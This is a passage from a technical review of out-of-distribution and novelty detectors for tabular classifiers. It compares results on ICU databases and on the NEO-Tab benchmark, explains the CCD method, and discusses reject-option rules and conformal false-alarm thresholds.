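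The best detector in these tests was a normalizing flow, a neural network that maps the training data to a Gaussian through reversible steps and uses the resulting density to detect outliers. It detected patients with COVID-19 with an AUROC above 90%, while PPCA and the autoencoders exceeded 70%. But the flow's AUROC was also above 90% for patients with only suspected COVID-19. The detector may have responded to symptoms the two groups shared, or to changes in care and record-keeping after 2016, when the public version of the Amsterdam data ends.

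The guidelines also recommend checking which columns contribute most to a high score, but this can be slow. Scoring one patient took less than 0.14 seconds with every detector, but explaining the score with SHAP, a common method for attributing a result to individual columns, took about 2 seconds for PPCA and 68 seconds for LOF.

### Twenty-four detectors on two databases

Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran the largest of the three comparisons, first released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They tested seven density-based detectors, including PPCA and LOF, and 17 detectors that use a trained classifier. They applied each of the 17 to a plain network, a ResNet (a network with residual connections) and an FT-Transformer, which learns how strongly each column should influence the others.

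The far-OOD tests drew their OOD patients from the other database and used only variables found in both. In the near-OOD age test, patients over 70 were in-distribution and younger patients were OOD. In the near-OOD care-unit test, patients first admitted to the cardiovascular unit were in-distribution.

The table gives AUROC for a selection of the detectors.

| Detector | Far-OOD, trained on eICU | Far-OOD, trained on MIMIC-IV | Care unit, MIMIC-IV | Age, eICU | Age, MIMIC-IV |
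|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPCA | 96.7% | 99.8% | 75.1% | 51.3% | 56.8% |
| Autoencoder | 96.5% | 99.8% | 79.4% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| LOF | 96.5% | 99.2% | 73.5% | 49.5% | 55.3% |
| Normalizing flow | 100.0% | 87.4% | 31.8% | 49.7% | 51.6% |
| Softmax baseline, plain network | 51.2% | 13.4% | 66.0% | 46.3% | 52.4% |
| Softmax baseline, FT-Transformer | 74.3% | 66.1% | 77.6% | 48.1% | 53.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, plain network | 84.3% | 98.9% | 68.0% | 51.7% | 53.8% |
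| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 96.9% | 99.7% | 74.0% | 51.6% | 55.4% |

When a plain network was trained on MIMIC-IV, the softmax baseline scored most eICU patients as more familiar than the Boston patients in MIMIC-IV. The Mahalanobis distance on the same network separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the network's latent space contained the difference even though its probabilities gave the wrong order. Reversing the softmax score would not reliably fix this, because the score performs close to chance when the network is trained on eICU.

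Several of the classifier-based detectors that failed use similar scores, so their failures are less varied evidence than their number suggests. With two classes, dividing the raw scores by a temperature cannot change the order of the softmax scores, apart from rounding, so the two versions have nearly the same AUROC (13.4% and 13.3%). Three related scores have AUROCs between 13% and 15%.

The FT-Transformer avoided these inverted rankings and predicted mortality best. But Azizmalayeri and colleagues found in a two-feature example that its confidence grew in some directions away from the data. Among the methods that use a classifier, the Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet gave the best far-OOD results. PPCA, which uses no classifier, came within 0.2 points of them. The normalizing flow, which had done so well in Amsterdam, ranged from 31.8% to 100%.

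Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider far-OOD detection almost solved, but an AUROC of 96.5% can still mean many false alarms. For the autoencoder trained on eICU, FPR95 was 17.5%. If OOD patients are the positive class, as the paper's definition of the detector suggests, catching 95% of the patients from Boston would mean wrongly flagging about one in six eICU patients. It is also unclear which differences between patients the detectors relied on. The columns include the number of measurements in each time window, so if one hospital records heart rate every five minutes and another every hour, those counts alone could separate their patients.

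### One column multiplied by ten

The benchmark repeats the corrupted-column test with 100 randomly chosen columns for each factor. Multiplying by ten resembles a misplaced decimal point.

| Detector | eICU, × 10 | eICU, × 1,000 | MIMIC-IV, × 10 | MIMIC-IV, × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 84.4% | 90.5% | 78.4% | 86.9% |
| PPCA | 80.7% | 89.7% | 76.9% | 86.6% |
| Autoencoder | 80.5% | 90.0% | 76.4% | 86.6% |
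| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet | 74.4% | 91.3% | 72.4% | 85.4% |
| Softmax baseline, FT-Transformer | 50.9% | 71.3% | 48.4% | 62.9% |
| Softmax baseline, plain network | 40.5% | 14.2% | 45.7% | 21.8% |

At a factor of ten, LOF did best on both databases, and PPCA and the autoencoder also outperformed every classifier-based detector. One likely reason is that these three methods work on the original columns, while a classifier may have learned to give the corrupted column little weight. At a factor of 1,000, the Mahalanobis distance did about as well, because even a small weight then produces a large change in the latent space.

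Multiplication does not always create a clear difference from the familiar data, so the remaining errors are weaker evidence of room for improvement than Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue. Ulmer and colleagues standardised their columns, and multiplying a standardised value of 0.1 by ten gives 1, which is ordinary. If a column follows a bell curve and this multiplication comes after standardisation, a detector that checked only the multiplied column would still have an AUROC of just 94%. A value of zero doesn't change whatever the factor, which may be why most of the better detectors level off at around 85% to 90%.

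### Should a detector flag patients under 70?

On the age test, every detector in the benchmark scored between 44% and 57%. Splitting by sex gave similar results, from 43% to 55%. Whether these scores count as failures depends on what the detector is for.

A hospital that has approved a model only for patients over 70 can check the age column and doesn't need a detector. Groups defined by age or sex are useful in a benchmark mainly as stand-ins for unrecorded differences. Flagging a new group does harm if predictions for it remain accurate. For the eICU network trained on men, a detector that flagged every woman and no men would have withheld predictions that were nearly as good as usual.

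The same applies to entire hospitals. When Ulmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network on one database and tested it on the other, its mortality AUROC was 87% in both directions, slightly higher than within either database. A detector that referred all those patients to a doctor would have scored well on the far-OOD test while removing good predictions. (AUROC only measures whether the network ranks patients correctly by risk. The predicted risks themselves could still be too high or too low in the new hospital.)

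In other applications, models did perform worse on OOD patients. Azizmalayeri's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, reports this for models that compare intensive-care units and models that predict falls. A benchmark would be more useful if it scored detectors on whether they find patients who get worse predictions, instead of on whether they recognise where a patient came from. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* moves in this direction by basing the score on the columns that matter for the model's predictions. That makes sense when the list of outcomes is fixed, as it is here, but it would be riskier for payment disputes, where the score could leave out the delivery column.

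### Overlapping patients or weak detectors?

A 69-year-old and a 71-year-old can have the same heart rate, blood pressure and blood pH, in which case no detector could use those measurements to tell them apart. Ulmer and colleagues plotted planned admissions in eICU and found them scattered among the other patients, which also suggests that the groups overlap.

The researchers had first checked that their groups differed by counting the columns whose averages differed significantly from those of the remaining patients. In MIMIC-III, 31% of columns did so for women and 64% for planned admissions. These percentages are weak evidence of whether detection is possible. With 20,000 stays split about evenly, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations is significant at their 1% level, but if a column with that difference is bell-shaped in both groups, it separates them with an AUROC of only 51%.

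Overlap is probably only part of the explanation. *Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)* trained models to predict fixed traits, including age, from features of intensive-care measurements. Models trained on MIMIC-IV and tested on eICU without retraining had AUROCs of 65% to 89%. The measurements therefore carry some information about such traits, and a model can extract it when it has labelled examples of both groups, but a detector has examples of only one group.

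The 24 detectors in the benchmark never train on the OOD group, so their scores alone cannot show whether poor detection comes from overlap between the groups or from a difference that the detectors missed. Training a classifier on labelled patients from both groups, using exactly the columns available to the detectors, can separate the two explanations. If the classifier reaches only 55%, overlap explains most of the poor detection, but if it reaches 85%, the detectors missed a difference.

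In the care-unit test, the best methods reached an AUROC of almost 80%, which shows that some near-OOD groups are detectable. The flow scored 31.8%, meaning that it usually ranked patients from other units as more familiar than the cardiovascular patients it was trained on. This can happen when a new group lies in the dense middle of the training data. A detector that uses low density to identify unfamiliar patients will then rank the new group as typical, however well it models the familiar ones.

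### False alarms among patients who die

The benchmark does not report results separately for patients who survived and patients who died, so the false-alarm rate in the rare class is unknown. It could be much higher than the overall rate. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar patients in eICU, where 6.8% die, it could be flagging up to 74% of those who die. In MIMIC-IV, it could be flagging up to 40%.

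The Amsterdam tests give some reason to suspect that false alarms do concentrate there. Most detectors gave higher novelty scores to patients on ventilators and to those further from discharge. Patients who had died in intensive care were also easier to detect than patients transferred to another hospital's intensive-care unit, although only ten had died. Flagging these patients was correct in Amsterdam, because the model was meant for people about to leave the unit. In a model that predicts mortality, however, similar signs of severe illness mark the rare class, the patients who die. The effect should be weaker in such a model, since its training data include many severely ill patients, but PPCA and autoencoders fit mainly the patterns of the large majority who survive.

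Zadorozhny and colleagues warn about this risk and recommend monitoring the scores of underrepresented classes. They reject fitting a separate density for each class, arguing that the system would have to predict a patient's class before checking whether the patient is familiar. This objection is not convincing, because the Mahalanobis detector and Deep-MCDD score a row by its nearest class, which requires no prediction. The benchmark's version of eICU also includes about 3,700 patients who died, which should be enough to estimate a centre for that class.

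Researchers could measure the problem without new data or further training. They already have novelty scores for familiar test patients, and both databases record who died, so they could apply one threshold and count the false alarms separately among patients who died and among those who survived.

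## Comparisons on rows from new customers, patients and periods

The hospital studies counted a patient from a new hospital as out-of-distribution, even when the classifier still predicted well. Wu and colleagues instead study detectors that must accept known classes from new merchants or patients and flag only unknown classes. They call this open-entity detection, where an entity is whatever a group of rows belongs to, such as a merchant, a patient or a period of time.

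### What a random split leaves out

A random split spreads each merchant's rows across the training and test sets, as it does with the batches of gas readings. If a merchant has 100 disputes and a fifth of all rows go into the test set, about 80 of its disputes stay in the training set. Almost every known-class test row therefore comes from a merchant that also appears in the training set.

This is a problem only if the classifier will meet new entities. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tables, gives the example of two people working with the same transactions. One looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split gives a fair estimate. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and needs a temporal split, in which every test row is later than the training rows. A model meant for new hospitals needs a grouped split, which puts all of a hospital's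 rows in either the training set or the test set.

Wu and colleagues tested eight detectors on six BeyondArena tables, changing only where the known-class test rows came from. Every detector had a higher AUROC when these rows came from familiar entities instead of new ones, with gains from 5.2 points (isolation forest) to 15.8 points (Mahalanobis distance in TabPFN's latent space).

Most services see a mixture of the two. If a share π of the known-class rows comes from new merchants and the OOD rows stay the same, then:

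AUROC = (1 − π) × AUROC with familiar merchants + π × AUROC with new merchants

A random split measures the case where π is close to 0. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark for π = 1.

### Fourteen tables with only new entities

The benchmark, NEO-Tab, has 14 tables with at least three classes each. Six are the BeyondArena tables, and the others group their rows by an entity such as a person or a course. In each table, the smallest class with at least 30 rows is the unknown class. All test rows, known and unknown, come from entities absent from the training data.

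The main experiments use TabPFN v2, which limits the tables to 500 columns and fewer than ten known classes, so the payment table, with 943 columns, would be too wide. Wu and colleagues compared 17 detectors, including their own, CCD (Context-Calibrated Detection). The results table shows the mean AUROC for some of them.

| Detector | Familiar entities | New entities | Worst table, new entities |
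|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 67.6% | 56.6% | 13.1% |
| Local outlier factor | 74.0% | 66.5% | 31.3% |
| Nearest neighbours, latent space | 83.8% | 67.5% | 18.7% |
| OutFormer (pretrained, no labels) | 74.8% | 68.2% | 46.4% |
| Isolation forest | 71.3% | 70.5% | 41.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, original columns | 73.8% | 71.2% | 46.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, latent space | 85.6% | 73.6% | 50.6% |
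| Nearest neighbours, original columns | 78.6% | 74.2% | 48.5% |
| CCD | 86.5% | 81.8% | 48.8% |

CCD is 8.2 points ahead of the Mahalanobis distance in the latent space on rows from new entities, but less than one point ahead on rows from familiar entities. Its practical advantage therefore depends on how many rows come from new entities.

The same is true of the choice between latent space and original columns. Nearest neighbours work better in the latent space for familiar entities and on the original columns for new ones. By the formula above, the two are equally good when about 44% of the known-class rows come from new entities. A company with a few new merchants a month would do better with the latent space, and one that has just entered a new country might do better with the original columns.

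Wu and colleagues conclude that random splits overestimate the performance of every detector they tested, but two detectors did slightly better on average with new entities. A one-class support vector machine (a close relative of SVDD) gained 0.2 points, and ECOD, which checks how extreme the value in each column is, gained 0.6. The isolation forest lost less than a point. These detectors respond mainly to values that are extreme for the whole table, and an ordinary dispute at a new merchant may have no such values.

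### Unknown classes with the most confident predictions

On four tables, the softmax baseline has an AUROC between 13% and 24%, so it usually ranks rows from the unknown class as more familiar than rows from the known classes.

One of these tables contains recordings of gestures. TabPFN's median confidence on it is 98% for known-class rows from familiar entities, 76% for rows from the unknown class, and 51% for known-class rows from new entities. In a random split, the known-class test rows come from familiar entities, so the unknown class correctly appears less familiar than the known classes. When the known-class test rows come from new entities, the unknown class appears more familiar than they do.

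On the other three tables, TabPFN becomes more confident as rows get further from the labelled ones. This can happen if an unknown class looks like an exaggerated version of a known one, such as payments of around $5,000 when the known classes have payments of around $50 and $500.

In both situations the original columns can still contain the difference, and a nearest-neighbour detector on those columns reaches about 85% on three of the four tables. Reversing the softmax score would not be a safe remedy, because the ordinary softmax baseline is the best of all 17 detectors on two other tables.

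### In-context models and boosted trees

The softmax baseline's AUROC falls more for in-context models than for other classifiers when entities are new. Wu and colleagues found that replacing familiar entities with new ones lowered this AUROC by 8.5 to 9.2 points for three in-context models, 5.1 for CatBoost, which uses gradient-boosted trees, and 2.1 for TabM, a neural network trained on each table.

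A likely reason is that an in-context model compares each new row directly with the labelled rows, so it benefits when they include other rows from the same merchant. CatBoost has already reduced the labelled rows to fixed splits, and a dispute at a new merchant can land in the same leaves as one at a familiar merchant. On a table of fetal heart recordings, TabPFN's confidence in its correct predictions fell with distance from the labelled rows more than twice as steeply as the trees' confidence did.

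A smaller loss does not make CatBoost a better detector, because a detector near chance has little performance to lose. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) report absolute figures from random samples of known rows in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*. They held out each class of four datasets in turn and used the highest predicted probability to detect it. The table shows AUROC for four of their seven classifiers.

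| Classifier | Eye movements | Contraceptive choice | Red wine | White wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50.9% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CatBoost | 50.7% | 51.2% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| Simple neural network | 50.3% | 52.7% | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| TabPFN v2 | 51.1% | 52.2% | 53.3% | 66.7% |

The simple neural network detected new classes better than TabPFN v2 on two of the four tables, although Cheng and colleagues conclude that TabPFN v2 is consistently better than the other models on all four. On the first two tables, no classifier did much better than guessing. The wine results vary more, but all are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that the test sets contained only a few rows.

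The low scores may partly reflect how they were calculated. Cheng and colleagues describe labelling a row as new if the classifier's confidence falls within a fixed interval. If they calculated AUROC from these yes-or-no labels, they discarded most of the ranking. They also report that, on the eye-movement table, the random forest gave 72% of rows from held-out classes a top probability between 40% and 60%, compared with 14% for TabPFN. The forest's AUROC of 50.9% suggests that it was about as unsure about known rows, so the higher percentage may not mean that it was better at detecting new classes.

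The accuracy of in-context models on new entities is improving, which might also reduce their loss of confidence. In *Beyond IID*, conventional trees and neural networks still predicted better than in-context models on tables with grouped splits. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the company's newest model matches the best conventional models on the grouped and temporal tables with up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs tuned its synthetic training data towards grouped tables. Wu and colleagues used the much older TabPFN v2 for their main results and did not test this model, so their figures may overstate the problem for current ones. (Advice on imbalanced data has changed between versions too. Cheng and colleagues recommended TabPFN v2 for balanced classes, whereas *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2.5 in Open Environments* considers its successor suitable for imbalanced ones.)

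### How CCD creates new merchants from old ones

To an in-context model, a merchant is new if none of its rows are among the labelled rows. CCD uses this to find out how known-class rows from new merchants score, without any OOD data or retraining:

1. Divide the labelled rows into up to five parts, keeping each merchant's rows together. Withhold one part at a time and score its rows using only the others. Then repeat this with a random division, which shows how rows from familiar merchants score.
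2. For each type of score, collect the values from the withheld merchants as a reference. Find the percentile of a new row's score in this reference and convert it to a position on a standard bell curve. The 50th percentile becomes 0 and the 97.7th becomes 2.
3. Do this for three distances. One is the average distance to the ten nearest labelled rows in the original columns. Another is the same average using only the directions that best separate the known classes. The third is the Mahalanobis distance in the model's latent space.
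4. Give less weight to distances that react strongly to new merchants. If S is the chance that a row from a withheld merchant gets a larger distance than a row from a familiar one, the weight is proportional to 1 − 2|S − ½|. Add the weighted distances and rescale the sum to a standard deviation of 1 on the withheld merchants. Call the result v.
5. Convert the model's confidence in the same way, with low confidence giving a high value u. Its weight a is the share of rows from withheld merchants that the model still predicts with more than 90% confidence.
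6. Combine them into the novelty score (v + a × u) / (1 + a).

Suppose a dispute's three distances have bell-curve values of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5, and S values of 75%, 60% and 65%. The weights before scaling are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, or 25%, 40% and 35% of the total. The weighted sum is 1.43, and if its standard deviation on the withheld merchants is 0.75, v is 1.9. If the model is somewhat more confident than usual (u = −0.5) and a is 0.6, the novelty score is (1.9 − 0.3) / 1.6 = 1.0.

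Because a is at most 1, the distances always make up at least half of the score, so CCD still works on tables where the softmax baseline fails. On the four tables where the baseline's AUROC was 24% or less, CCD's was between 77% and 87%.

The reference is reliable only if future merchants resemble past ones. For temporal tables, CCD withholds one of five time blocks. When it withholds a middle block, the labelled rows still include rows from later blocks. Generalizing to a period between known periods is easier than generalizing to one after them, so the reference may understate how unusual next year's rows will look.

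### Where CCD's advantage comes from

Wu and colleagues removed or changed one part of CCD at a time.

| Version | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.8% |
| Nearest neighbours in the original columns removed | 81.7% |
| Equal weights for the three distances | 81.1% |
| Latent-space distance removed | 80.4% |
| Distance in the class-separating directions removed | 79.4% |
| Confidence allowed to replace the distances | 79.4% |
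| Confidence removed | 78.4% |

Combining different kinds of evidence clearly helps. The weights based on sensitivity to new merchants add only 0.7 points.

None of these versions tests the central idea of calibrating on held-out merchants instead of familiar ones. Calibration converts each distance to a percentile, which keeps the rows in the same order, so it cannot change the AUROC of a single distance. It affects the ranking only when scores are combined. Comparing the method with a version calibrated on the random split would show how much calibrating on held-out merchants contributes.

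CCD's lead over nearest neighbours also depends on which class is unknown. Wu and colleagues compared it with a nearest-neighbour detector whose k they had tuned to be least sensitive to new entities. With the smallest eligible class held out, CCD led by 7.4 points and did better on 12 of the 14 tables. With the second-smallest class held out, it led by 4.8 points (68.9% against 64.1%). When they held out each class with at least 30 rows in turn, the average lead was 5.8 points.

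These consistent leads are good evidence that CCD improves on nearest neighbours. The evidence is weaker that it improves on the latent-space Mahalanobis distance or on a label-free detector built on TabPFN, which averaged 74.9%. CCD's lead over each was about as large, but varied too much between tables to be statistically significant.

The same team designed the benchmark and CCD. They developed CCD on some entities and evaluated it on others, which guards against tuning to particular merchants or patients. But both sets of entities came from the same tables, so the chosen distances and settings may suit these tables better than others. CCD kept its lead with two other in-context models. Another laboratory would still need to test it on new tables.

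Even the best detector, CCD, makes many errors, with an FPR95 of 50.3%. This means it flags about half of the known-class rows when it catches 95% of the unknown ones or, if known-class rows count as positive, accepts about half of the unknown rows when it accepts 95% of the known ones.

NEO-Tab also does not show how often the detectors flag rare known classes. Holding out a rare class tests whether a detector can recognise it as unknown, but the results combine all the known classes. CCD has the same weakness, since its reference pools the withheld rows of every class.

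A rare class can also distort the reference. If all 20 of its rows come from one merchant, withholding that merchant removes the class from the labelled rows. Its rows then score like rows from an unknown class, but CCD records their scores as normal for known classes. This makes rows from unknown classes look less unusual. A team could check for this by counting the merchants in each class.

### Thousands of tables without class labels

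Fourteen tables are few for ranking 17 detectors. Much larger comparisons exist for detectors that ignore class labels. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MACRODATA*, compared 14 of them on 2,446 datasets in three collections:

- OddBench has 790 real tables in which one label marks something abnormal, such as a fraud or a failure.
- OvRBench has 856 real tables made from classification problems, with the largest class as normal and a sample of the others as outliers.
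- SynBench has 800 artificial tables.

The detectors trained on half of the normal rows, and the test set contained the other half and the outliers.

*From Zero to Hero* introduces OutFormer, a detector pretrained on about 1.5 million artificial tables with labelled outliers. For a new table, OutFormer takes normal rows as context and estimates whether each test row is an outlier, averaging over 50 random selections of rows and columns. Another pretrained detector, TabPFN-OD, uses TabPFN to predict each column from the others and takes the average error as the novelty score.

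The table gives average ranks by AUROC, with 1 the best possible and 14 the worst.

| Detector | OddBench | OvRBench | SynBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to nearest neighbours (DTE-NP) | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| OutFormer | 5.6 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Ensemble of Gaussian mixtures | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| TabPFN-OD | 6.1 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Local outlier factor | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
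| Isolation forest | 7.4 | 7.3 | 11.4 |

On real tables, nearest-neighbour methods do about as well as the pretrained detectors, and the isolation forest does somewhat worse. In *From Zero to Hero*, which tested more than 1,500 tables, OutFormer's AUROC was statistically tied with TabPFN-OD's and with those of both nearest-neighbour methods. OutFormer beat the isolation forest on 55% of the tables and lost on 38%. One of the nearest-neighbour methods, DTE-NP, comes from research on diffusion models, but Ding and colleagues show that it ranks rows by their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours.

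OutFormer's significant lead over all 13 competitors on the combined 2,446 datasets is due in large part to SynBench. OutFormer's developers also built the benchmark, and they generated SynBench's tables from the same kinds of distributions they had used to train OutFormer. The AUPR results on OddBench are stronger evidence for OutFormer, which significantly outperformed every other method there.

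These rankings carry over only partly to a classifier with several known classes. Randomly dividing the normal rows puts the same merchants or patients in both training and testing. On NEO-Tab, OutFormer scores higher than the isolation forest on entities seen in training (74.8% against 71.3%) but lower on new ones (68.2% against 70.5%). Ding and colleagues also left out tables on which a random forest trained with labelled outliers did not reach an AUROC of 60%, which removes some of the hardest near-OOD cases. In OddBench, they dropped the categorical columns, so a payment table would lose its merchant categories.

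OvRBench comes closest to a held-out-class test, but it treats every class except the largest as a source of outliers. In the payment table, it would treat third-party fraud as normal and first-party fraud as the outlier. A detector would then score better for flagging the rare class that the card company needs it to accept.

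## Thresholds, false alarms and evidence from working systems

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a working system uses only one. The right threshold depends on the consequences of errors and referrals and on how many OOD rows arrive.

### When a referral costs less than an error

C. K. Chow showed where to set the threshold for familiar inputs in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a wrong label costs 1 and a referral costs c, the system should refer a row when the chance of mislabelling it exceeds c. That chance is one minus the highest class probability, so Chow's rule is the softmax baseline with a cutoff of 1 − c on that probability. If a mislabelled dispute costs $50 and a review costs $10, c is 0.2 and the system should return any label with a probability above 80%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive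 Classification* (2020) points out, it then makes no difference to the decision whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class works better.

Chow's rule also assumes that every row belongs to a known class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for rows that could belong to more than one known class, from novelty rejection, for rows unlike the training data. A softmax threshold cannot do both reliably, and *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case in which it fails. Suppose one dispute has a 45% chance of being each of two types of fraud and a 10% chance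 of being legitimate. Another has a 5% chance of being each type of fraud and a 90% chance of being legitimate. A classifier trained only on the two types of fraud gives each type a 50% probability for both disputes, so no softmax threshold can separate them.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend Chow's rule to OOD rows. The system should refer a row when the following score exceeds the cost of referring an ID row:

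s(x) = r(x) + (cost of labelling an OOD row − cost of referring it) × π/(1 − π) × g(x)

Here r(x) is the expected loss from using the classifier's label if the row is ID, and π is the share of OOD rows. g(x) is the likelihood of the row's features among OOD rows divided by their likelihood among ID rows. If π is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

Suppose a wrong label incurs a loss of 1, a referral incurs a loss of 0.2, and the share of rows that are OOD, π, is one in a thousand. The system should refer a dispute labelled with 88% probability only if its features are at least 100 times as likely among OOD rows as among in-distribution rows. For a label with 100% probability, this ratio must be at least 250. If one row in ten were OOD, the two thresholds would fall to 0.9 and 2.25. The built-in rule in Chudasama and colleagues' DNN-GDITD uses neither the losses nor π.

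Franc, Paplham and Prusa prove in *SCOD* (2024) that ID rows alone are not enough to learn the best rule without further assumptions, which is also true of OOD detection in general. They estimate this rule from ID rows plus an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD rows, which a company could collect from its incoming cases.

A simpler approach adds a novelty score to a measure of doubt about the label. In an artificial example in the 2023 paper, the system had to accept at least 70% of ID rows and at most 20% of OOD rows. With the ratio alone, the classifier mislabelled 15.7% of the accepted ID rows. Combining the ratio with the chance of error reduced this to 13.3%. The chance of error alone could not meet both limits.

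### Five thousand alerts for eighty unfamiliar rows

Suppose a company receives 100,000 disputes, of which 100 are OOD and 1,000 belong to a rare class. Its detector flags 5% of ID rows. Because rare-class rows tend to look more novel, the detector could reach that rate by flagging 25% of the rare class and 4.8% of the common class. If it also catches 80 of the OOD rows, it produces about 5,080 alerts, and 1.6% of them are OOD rows.

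The table also shows two stricter thresholds. It assumes that the novelty scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width.

| ID rows flagged | OOD rows caught | Rare-class rows flagged | Common-class rows flagged | Share of alerts that are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 250 | 4,747 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 56 | 86 | 914 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 26 | 16 | 84 | 21% |

This detector has an AUROC of 96%, similar to the best far-OOD results for models trained on eICU. At five minutes per alert, reviewing everything flagged at the first threshold would take about 420 hours, or more than five hours for each OOD row found. Reviewers who see about 60 false alarms for every true detection may also stop looking carefully. To catch 80 OOD rows with no more than 80 false alarms, a detector could flag at most 0.08% of ID rows.

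The harm to rare-class detection depends on what happens after the referral. The company loses time if a reviewer labels the 250 rows correctly, but it misses the frauds if the fallback rule is to pay the claim. In the second case, a classifier that recognises 90% of the rare class would catch only 67.5% of it, assuming it is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged rows.

A stricter threshold flags fewer rare-class rows but treats the two classes more unequally. At the first threshold, a rare-class row is about five times as likely to be flagged as a common-class row. At the strictest, it is about 19 times as likely, because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly.

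All these figures depend on the share of OOD rows, which a company seldom knows. If it records every label, it can estimate the share from the number of labels that have appeared only once. With 10,000 past rows and 40 such labels, the Good–Turing estimate gives a 40/10,000, or 0.4%, chance that the next row has a new label. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turn this into a formal test in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*. The test assumes that new labels keep appearing as they did in the past, so a sudden change in customers' behaviour would invalidate it. It is also of little use for a table whose owner has merged all unusual cases into two or three labels.

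### Setting the false-alarm rate with known rows

Novelty scores have no common scale, so a default threshold may be badly wrong. CaTaBra's *Out-of-Distribution* documentation states that the "probabilities" from this open-source tool for tabular data need not lie between 0 and 1. Its autoencoder still has a default threshold of 0.5, but a reconstruction error of 0.5 may be ordinary in one table and extreme in another.

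Conformal methods set the threshold using calibration rows, which are known rows kept out of training. With n calibration rows, the conformal p-value of a new row x is:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration rows with a novelty score at least as high as x's) / (n + 1)

If a new ID row comes from the same distribution as the calibration rows, it is equally likely to take any rank among them. Flagging rows with a p-value of 5% or less therefore flags at most 5% of ID rows on average, whatever that distribution is. The guarantee holds for any novelty score, but flagging with a poor score will catch few OOD rows.

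The average false-alarm rate is taken over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. As *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) emphasises, the set it actually drew may give a higher rate. With 99 calibration rows, a threshold set for a 5% rate has about a one in ten chance of flagging more than 8% of ID rows. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for choosing a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below its target with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

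A team can also limit the share of alerts that are false. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that a standard correction for multiple tests does this on average. In the example, finding 80 OOD rows among 160 alerts would require a p-value threshold of 0.5 × 160/100,000, or 0.08%. With fewer than 1,249 calibration rows, no p-value can be that small.

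### A separate threshold for each class

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate overall can still have a 25% rate in the rare class. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that the detector flags 5% of the ID rows the classifier labels first-party fraud and 5% of those it labels third-party. This limits the false-alarm rate for each predicted class, but the rate for a true class can still exceed 5%. If the classifier mislabels 400 of the 1,000 rare rows as common, the detector could flag all 400 and still flag no more than 5% of the rows labelled common.

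Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, avoid this by testing each row against every known class. The p-value for class k uses only the n_k calibration rows of that class:

p_k(x) = (1 + number of class-k calibration rows that fit class k no better than x does) / (n_k + 1)

With a 5% threshold, the system keeps every label whose p-value is above 5%. If no labels remain, it flags the row as OOD. If two remain, it can refer the row as ambiguous.

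A row loses its true label at most 5% of the time on average, so the detector flags at most 5% of each class on average. In the example, this would reduce the expected number of rare-class rows flagged from 250 to no more than 50. The guarantee still holds if the class shares change, but not if the data within a class change, such as when frauds occur at new merchants. However, a looser threshold for the rare class lets in more OOD rows that resemble it.

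The method fails when a class has very few calibration rows. With ten, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 9.1%, so the system can never reject that class at the 5% level. Because the system flags a row only when it rejects every class, this one class prevents it from flagging any row, even one far from all the training data.

Nineteen calibration rows are enough to make rejection possible, since 1/20 is exactly 5%. But the threshold is then the most extreme of the 19 scores, which may belong to a mislabelled row. There is also a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate for the class exceeds 10%. Setting rows aside for calibration also leaves fewer for training.

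Several methods share information between classes:

- Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, choose thresholds between the shared value and the separate class values.
- *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups similar classes and calibrates each group together.
- Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, predict a class's threshold from the classifier's weights, even if the class has no calibration rows.

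Octadion and colleagues tested their method on 300 ImageNet classes without calibration images. For the worst-served class, the share of images whose prediction set included the correct label rose by 5.8 percentage points. They also found that with fewer than about 35 test images per class, the test could not show an improvement even when the thresholds were chosen using the test labels. A team with only 20 rows from a rare class therefore cannot verify that its threshold for that class works.

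These methods suit problems with many classes. Octadion and colleagues predict each class's threshold from nine of its properties, which requires at least 11 classes with calibration data. The payment table has two known classes, and grouping them would restore the shared threshold. For such a table, it is more realistic to accept a higher false-alarm rate in the rare class or collect more labelled rows.

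### Tests on stored intrusion, malware and fraud data

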